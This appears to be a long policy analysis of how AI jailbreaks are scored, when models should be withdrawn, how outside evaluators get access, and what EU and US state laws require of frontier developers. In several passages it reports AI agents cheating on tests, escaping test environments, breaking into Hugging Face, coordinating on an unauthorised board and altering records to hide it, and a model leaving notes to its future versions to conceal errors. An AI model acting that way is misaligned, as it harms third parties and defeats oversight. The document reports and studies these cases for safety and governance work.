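A provider that scores its own flaws has an interest in finding zero gain. The ban on lowering a score does not help if the first score is too low. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepts that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but expresses concern about Anthropic's attempt to write rules for the whole industry. CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from several companies.

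Governments have interests too. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether hostility to Anthropic, rather than security, motivated the June order. Publishing the scores and the reasons for them, but not the method, would make bias on either side easier to spot.

Several weak findings can add up to a serious one. For example, an attack might have five steps, each unlocked by a different narrow jailbreak. Weaker models can manage any single step, so every jailbreak is scored CJS-0. But weaker models may be unable to carry out all five steps in sequence, and an attacker with all five jailbreaks would then gain a great deal. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a level when findings combine, but doesn't make clear whether they can reopen a finding whose scoring stopped at zero. Five separate reporters wouldn't know about one another's findings, so the provider would have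 to look for the combination.

CNAS's rival test also has four axes, and one of them, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent, which matters for any attack with several steps.

The scale fits biology less well than software. Log4Shell became less dangerous after 2021 largely because defenders learned to detect and patch it, but nobody can patch the human body in the same way. If a recipe for a pathogen became public, the rating for a jailbreak that revealed it would fall to zero capability gain, even though the world had become more dangerous. That rating would be correct for the jailbreak, but a provider could mistake a run of zeros for evidence of safety. Assessors would also struggle to measure the gain, because they cannot safely follow a recipe to see whether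 it works.

Anthropic designed the scale only for cyber jailbreaks, and it does not work for harms to users. A chatbot that doubles a child's medicine dose gives attackers no new ability, so the flaw would score CJS-0. Whether to withdraw a model with such a flaw should depend on how many people the flaw reaches, how badly it hurts them and whether they can recover, as well as how much disruption the withdrawal would cause. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, OpenAI could restore the previous version, so nobody lost the product.

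Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. It has four axes much like the draft's, each scored from 0 to 3, and a baseline that moves as models improve. The top score for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, which an assessor can check by running both through the same tasks. The provider should still deal with a flaw that scores zero, but through ordinary policies and security ratings. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on this first version before then.

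Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems from software security. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do. A jailbreak score, like a CVSS score, doesn't determine what the provider should do. Two jailbreaks may both rate as high, but if the provider can block one within an hour and doesn't know how to block the other, only the second may justify withdrawing the model.

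### The argument over recall

Anthropic's case against the order rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. No provider can make a model that resists every jailbreak.
2. If any jailbreak were enough to require withdrawal, providers could not keep frontier models on public release.
3. The decision to withdraw a model should therefore depend on how severe the jailbreak is.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Outside testers keep breaking well-defended models, and CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, so it will always misclassify some requests. Anthropic says only that it suspects perfect resistance is not possible today, but the argument holds even with this weaker claim.

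The second premise describes a stricter rule than the one the government says it applied. According to Sacks, officials gave Anthropic a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model. That rule would not end public release if fixes took hours, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If someone reported one minor jailbreak a month and each took that long to settle, the model would be unavailable about 60% of the time. Few hospitals or software companies would build on such a product. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts that officials demanded guardrails nobody could bypass, which no provider could build.

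One narrow jailbreak is not enough to show that public access to such models does more harm than good. Someone could consistently accept both premises and still oppose any public release of these models, but they would have to show that harm in some other way. For anyone who thinks some public release is acceptable, the argument's conclusion seems right.

The strongest argument for pausing access immediately is that nobody knows how severe a jailbreak is when the report arrives. A method that has produced three harmless results may produce a dangerous one on the fourth try. The provider can end a pause whenever it chooses, but a successful attack on a hospital or a bank may do permanent damage. A provider that cannot quickly establish the worst a jailbreak could do should therefore pause access first and investigate afterwards.

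Pausing access to a model makes sense as long as q × H is greater than C, where q is the chance that the flaw is severe, H is the harm a severe flaw would do each day the model stays available, and C is the loss from each day of the pause. If H is 200 times C, the provider should pause unless it is more than 99.5% sure that the flaw is mild. H could be that large for a model with Mythos's hacking skills. But C includes more than lost sales, because a pause also harms security by keeping the model from defenders. Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security.

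This reply justifies a short pause for a specific test, because q changes as results come in. For the Amazon report, the obvious test was to run the same code through older models and then try the method on harder code. An independent team could probably have done much of this in a few days.

The pause could also have been partial. Anthropic's system already sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so the company could have sent all security work there for a few days and left Fable 5 available for everything else. This would have worked only if the classifiers could recognise the requests that had got past them. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to send all programming to the older model, which would have disrupted customers much more, but still far less than a complete shutdown.

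Based on the public evidence, a brief, partial pause was reasonable, but a worldwide withdrawal was disproportionate. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and proof that a hostile group was already using the method would change this judgement. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. CNAS proposes responses that get stronger with the severity of the flaw, from patching one jailbreak, to restricting access by verified identity, to ending public access. In June the government had no agreed way to choose among these responses.

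### Whom to tell

Amazon told the provider about the flaw first, as the usual practice recommends, but the model was offline three days after launch, and the researchers who found the flaw had no say in that. Someone who reports a flaw to a senior official should expect to lose control of what happens next. Jassy had said all frontier models worried him, but the order applied to only one company.

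Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence at first. A written report is harder to misunderstand. It should include the results of running the same requests on two or three older models, so the provider can see at once whether the jailbreak adds anything. This comparison later became the centre of the dispute. The report should also state what the tester did not try, such as harder targets, and declare any interest in the outcome. Anyone judging Amazon's report needs to know that Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor, although this does not make its finding false.

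Someone who finds a flaw may still have good reason to report it to the government if the provider dismisses a serious finding, as officials say Anthropic did, or if several companies' models share the flaw. A technical body such as CAISI is then a better choice than a minister, because its staff can repeat the test before anyone decides how to respond. Evidence that attackers are already using a jailbreak would justify telling the provider and the technical body at the same time.

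Reporting a serious jailbreak only to the provider no longer keeps it from officials. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that a June 2026 executive order established. Before they send the details, researchers who fear that their report will lead to another ban should ask the provider what it will pass on and when.

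## What is lost and gained when the public is kept out

A provider that doesn't release a model to the public avoids having to withdraw it later. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited a model, or part of one, to selected users. Limiting access protects people from some kinds of misuse, but everyone else then has to rely on what the company and the selected users tell them about the model.

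### What the companies held back

Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and, later, Mythos 5. In its *System Card* for Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

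OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under its own safety framework. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described Astra as its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and, according to Business Today, initially restricted access to the whole model.

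Restricting a model mainly gives defenders time to patch flaws before open models catch up, which AISI estimates takes four to seven months. The Glasswing partners have used that time to find a great many flaws. A company outside the programme may have just as many flaws in its software, but it gets no head start unless a partner happens to look at its code.

### What the public has to take on trust

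Outsiders cannot measure how well Mythos 5 breaks into computers, so they cannot judge whether it is dangerous enough to justify the restriction. They also cannot see how carefully the approved users guard their accounts. They can test whether the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but they cannot measure how well it could hack if it did not refuse.

When a company calls its model too dangerous for the public, it also advertises the model. The warning may still be true, and AISI's tests of early versions of Mythos 5 provide some check on Anthropic's claim. The American government gives the public less information. According to AI Safety Newsletter, the White House has announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but is not publishing it, so outsiders cannot see what standard officials apply.

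Expert testers can also get very different estimates from the same test, depending on how they score it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release by estimating its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

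METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Because GPT-5.6 Sol then went on public sale, other groups can set it their own long tasks and decide how to treat cheating. Only people Anthropic admits can test the hacking skills of Mythos 5 in this way.

### Testing by invitation

Before a release, invited evaluators test the model in place of the public, usually for a few weeks. The European Union's Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as the norm. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, but had only one week with GPT-4.5 earlier that year. In a week, a team can run the tests it has ready but has little time to design new ones for that model or to repeat a test that broke.

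METR also spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the model from before the final version. The final version is the right one to test because it is the one people will use, but it tends to arrive close to launch, so an earlier checkpoint gives testers more time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model got both an early checkpoint and the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, another without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, while customers get only the final version.

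The provider usually has a say in what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

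Sato, who works at METR, has listed what METR left out of its report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He writes that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. He is probably right, but readers cannot check this without the missing text.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Testers' dependence on companies for access is also a problem. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an interviewee named Chan says testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". METR could evaluate models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' goodwill because anyone can download them. It lists those evaluations as having no company involvement.

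Secrecy can protect outside testers as well as developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation works only if both sides can keep their secrets. Developers need to protect their trade secrets and security, and evaluators need to keep their test questions from the developer because the next model may otherwise learn the answers in training.

### When the test itself is dangerous

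An agent with tools can do damage while a test is still running, whereas a chatbot that fails a test only writes a bad answer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how, during cybersecurity tests that should have been cut off from the internet, Claude models got online and broke into other organisations' computers.

Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations by the end of August 2026, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter, OpenAI went further and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India.

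Both pauses make sense, since a test that breaks into someone's computers harms people who never agreed to it. But a pause also shuts out independent testers when the public most needs their findings. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments. If that is right, outsiders who want to test the most capable agents will increasingly have to work inside the company, on systems it monitors.

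### The case that testing at release comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI models with ordinary products such as cars. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense because the car mainly endangers the people who will drive it, and it endangers hardly anyone outside the factory until it leaves. A powerful AI model may be dangerous even before its release, and METR gives three ways this could happen.

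- Thieves could steal the weights and use the model without any safeguards.
- Employees could misuse it in secret.
- AI agents at work inside the company could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves elsewhere.

By the time a company tests a model just before public release, it has already run the second and third of these risks, and the test does little about theft at any stage. METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release. A provider can take a model off its public service and stop its own staff from using it, but the weights remain, and someone can still steal them.

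METR wants to keep testing before release, which it thinks is probably necessary to guard against criminals who use a public service. It also wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. Companies should also secure the weights earlier, monitor internal use, and tell the public how they decide whether to go ahead, according to METR.

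A real example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of hacking skill. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 had joined the attack. The agents also experimented with altering their records to hide how they had completed tasks.

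Keeping the public out reduces the danger from the public, but this break-in came from the company's own testing, before any customer could use the prototype. A test at release would have come too late to prevent it, and limiting the release to trusted users would not have protected Hugging Face either.

The incident doesn't show how often this happens. The agents were taking a hacking test with weakened safeguards, and most staff don't use AI that way at work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The incident was therefore not isolated, but the rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many agent sessions there were in which such things could have happened.

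Outsiders could check part of what happened in the Hugging Face incident only because the agents attacked a company other than OpenAI. Hugging Face itself reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have known only what OpenAI chose to disclose. Experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

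### What the finished model may no longer show

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a narrower argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its aims or abilities. According to the paper, a scheming model escapes detection in its final version only if it meets two conditions. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing blatant while anyone can catch it, and its reasoning must be too obscure for people to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

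Halfway through training, a model might write openly that it is pleasing the grader in order to keep its own goals. Later training might stop it from writing this without changing those goals. Someone who tested the halfway version would then have had a warning that a tester who sees only the finished model would miss.

Apollo suggests three kinds of check. Evaluators could test intermediate checkpoints. With more access, they could inspect the training data and see whether the model was rewarded for deception. They could also review the developer's decisions, because a developer that repeatedly sees troubling reasoning and trains on better examples may teach the model to hide that reasoning, even if each correction is reasonable on its own.

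Some evidence suggests that observing a model during training can reveal safety problems. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. METR was reassured that this model's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR will worry more if later models misbehave less visibly, because they may have learned to evade the monitoring, and a traditional test before release cannot show whether they have.

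Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming would be much easier to spot during training. Nobody has yet seen a model scheme outside an experiment, so nobody knows the right test for it, and scheming might appear in a way that no check can detect. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself. But it has a good answer to the practical objection that outside testing delays a launch. Outsiders can study a training run while it is still going on, whereas a test of the final version delays the launch by as long as the test takes.

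METR has shown that companies can give outsiders access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. OpenAI accepts that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and concludes that companies must also monitor their models and be able to pause them.

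### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of the company's models).

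Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms are a clear improvement on METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion altogether.

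METR is in the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

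Anthropic compares the scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

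Anthropic's other choice of evaluator, Accenture, raises more doubt. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it has more to lose from an unfavorable report than METR does.

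### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI first tried outside review on a small scale. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI devices had to stay in the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed these in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

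OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the post in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the rest.

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
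- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model earns rewards for good results). It has preliminarily agreed to test the monitoring of agents again afterwards.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

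Depending on the assessment, OpenAI offers access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about 500 working days in total, compared with about 30 for the two researchers in the summer pilot.

Apollo and Goodfire have different terms for publication. Apollo will publish two reports, with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal weakens its case. It may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and it can say if OpenAI declines to confirm it. Goodfire will publish findings too, but its main audience is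 OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

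The criticism is fair if the arrangement is judged against Altman's promise. But the arrangement still improves on earlier practice, because METR can set its own priorities within a training run that outsiders would otherwise never have seen. The approved list is the weakest part, because an employee who knows an awkward fact is unlikely to share it through the employer.

### The dismissed researchers

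In October, weeks before the announcement, a dispute over that kind of conversation became public. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with that person. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

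Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

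The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A company may dismiss people who leak its designs. Disappearing messages look bad, but people also use them for innocent reasons. Whatever happened, employees who watched it will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

The alleged leak concerned possible new architectures, which the researchers had warned inside OpenAI could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Anthropic puts architecture off limits to METR too, because it says such information has a high risk of leaking. Both companies have real secrets to protect, but if a new design made a model's reasoning unreadable, an evaluator would need to know about it, and the redaction might hide the most important finding.

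### Few testers with deep access or many with little

| | A few testers with deep access | Many testers with ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | Hidden abilities, faults in training, misbehaviour in internal use, weak monitoring | Rare failures, harm in uses that nobody planned for, jailbreaks of the finished product |
| Independence | The provider chooses them and sets their scope | They choose themselves, but the provider can close their accounts |
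| Secrecy | Agreements limit what they may publish | They can publish what they see, but they cannot see causes |
| Security risk | They may hold secrets that thieves want, and agents under test may reach real systems | Attackers get the same access as testers, and successful methods can spread |
| Replication | Only another invited team can repeat the work | Anyone with an account can repeat it while the provider serves the version |

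Deep access carries a security risk. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several rival companies is an attractive target, and each new embedded team adds a place from which those secrets could leak.

A small team cannot replace the public in finding rare failures in everyday use. If six people each read 200 conversations a day for four months, they would read about 100,000. Even if they found no failures, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 failures a day at 100 million daily conversations. AI graders can read far more, and replaying old conversations catches some failures before launch, but neither tests the uses that people will invent for a new model. The public is therefore the better tester when the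 harm is minor, such as a rude answer or a bad recipe.

For weapons and major cyberattacks, a few testers should replace the public at first, because one success by the wrong person could do irreversible harm. These testers would also learn more than the public, because they can question a version that does not refuse. A company can still let the public test its safeguards without giving access to the dangerous skill, by inviting strangers to try to break them on a few fixed questions, as Anthropic did in 2025. It is therefore reasonable for Anthropic to restrict the hacking skills of Mythos 5 while selling the rest of the model, provided that testers it did not choose can also examine the restricted part.

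People with ordinary accounts can prove failures that are visible in a model's answers, such as unfair treatment or bad medical advice. An evaluator with deeper access may find the cause sooner, but no one has to work from Anthropic's offices to show that a chatbot gives one group worse advice than another. A finding that any critic can repeat is also more convincing than one that readers must take on trust from a redacted report.

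Millions of customers would add almost nothing to the search for deception that a model learns in training, theft of the weights or misuse by staff, because they never see the checkpoints or the company's internal agents. Only people inside can look for these dangers. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it, which is plainly true of teams of six. The assessors' reports will be most useful where they can state what the company withheld from them, as METR now can at Anthropic but could not after its summer pilot at OpenAI.

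## Legal duties that come with release

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and a company can end such an arrangement or never offer one. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose some duties on the largest developers. Between them, these laws cover assessing a model before release, publishing the results, monitoring it after release, reporting serious incidents and letting outsiders check. Training, internal use, release or harm may trigger a duty, depending on the law.

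### Which companies and which releases

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so training alone can trigger this duty.

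The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It covers anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two thresholds and applies from 1 January 2027.

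Illinois copied them too, in SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits do not apply until 2028. The law firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because frontier model developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

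In the EU, most duties depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model in the Union for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. A chatbot, an API and a free download of the weights can all count. A restricted release to a single European customer can also count, but a model that only American partners receive may never reach the Union market.

Under California law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners to protect their software therefore appears to be deployment, like the public launch of Fable 5. Lending a model to METR for testing is not deployment, and neither is internal use.

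| Duty | What triggers it in the EU | What triggers it in the three states |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Development and release, with a full assessment due before release | Release or extensive internal use, under the developer's own published framework |
| Publish the results | Release, though the full report goes only to the regulator | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
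| Watch after release | Release | No separate duty |
| Report incidents | Serious harm or, under the Code of Practice, a serious security breach | Harm above a high threshold, or dangerous deception by the model |
| Allow outside checks | Release, or a decision by the Commission to evaluate the model | Being a large developer, in Illinois only |

### Assessing a model before release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release and use. Providers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission expects providers to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents,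 loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that has not signed, such as Meta, must still show that it complies with the article in some other way. A signatory writes a safety framework, assesses each model against it, and decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

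The state laws prescribe no particular tests. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risk, uses outside assessors and reviews all this before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must then comply with what it wrote. The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

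- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information only if people can already find it in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A provider therefore cannot escape the definition by pointing out that a rival's poorly protected chatbot gives the same information. This partly answers the question of which baseline to use, which Anthropic's severity scale left open.

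None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, so a lot depends on the quality of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field only partly explains the low scores.

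The grades measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. But the written promise is what an attorney general can enforce under the state laws. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development, and a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would violate a framework under California's law. The law also penalises companies for breaking a framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives them a reason to promise less.

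### Publishing the results

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The law requires a large developer only to disclose the role of outside evaluators, so it could apparently comply by stating that none took part.

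Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's publication rules are nearly identical. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, also required the summaries to be machine-readable, to make the company's claims easier to verify.

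Signatories to Europe's Code must send a fuller report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office is therefore entitled to more detail than the public in California, but the European public has a weaker claim to see anything.

State law lets each large developer define in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier, which changed what the public could get from the model but left its weights the same. Because California defines a frontier model by its training, a new classifier probably doesn't require a new report. Without one, someone who relied on the June report would have outdated information about the safeguards.

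### Watching the model after release

The Code commits signatories to monitoring a model once it is on the market. It suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and running bug bounties. Signatories must also update their report to the AI Office when they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. The free access that the Code promises outside researchers is part of this monitoring.

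The state laws contain no general duty to monitor. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the developer decides how closely to look for them. This weakens the duty to report, because a company that reads little of its traffic will discover few incidents.

### Reporting incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

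| What happened | First report under the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Within 15 days |

California, New York and Illinois share a different list, with four kinds of "critical safety incident":

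- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

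California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives it 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

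New York's deadline is stricter than California's, and when it starts matters more than the number of days. California's starts when a company "discovers" an incident, and the company can spend weeks deciding whether it has. New York's starts when the company learns the facts, which is harder to dispute.

If thieves stole the weights of Mythos 5 but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not fit any of the four descriptions on the list. The Code would require a signatory to report the same theft within five days. The states' definition of catastrophic risk also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, however large the damage.

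The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injury, so only the clause on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents experimented with altering their records during a test, but the test measured hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. Whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable. The public might not learn how OpenAI resolved the question, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

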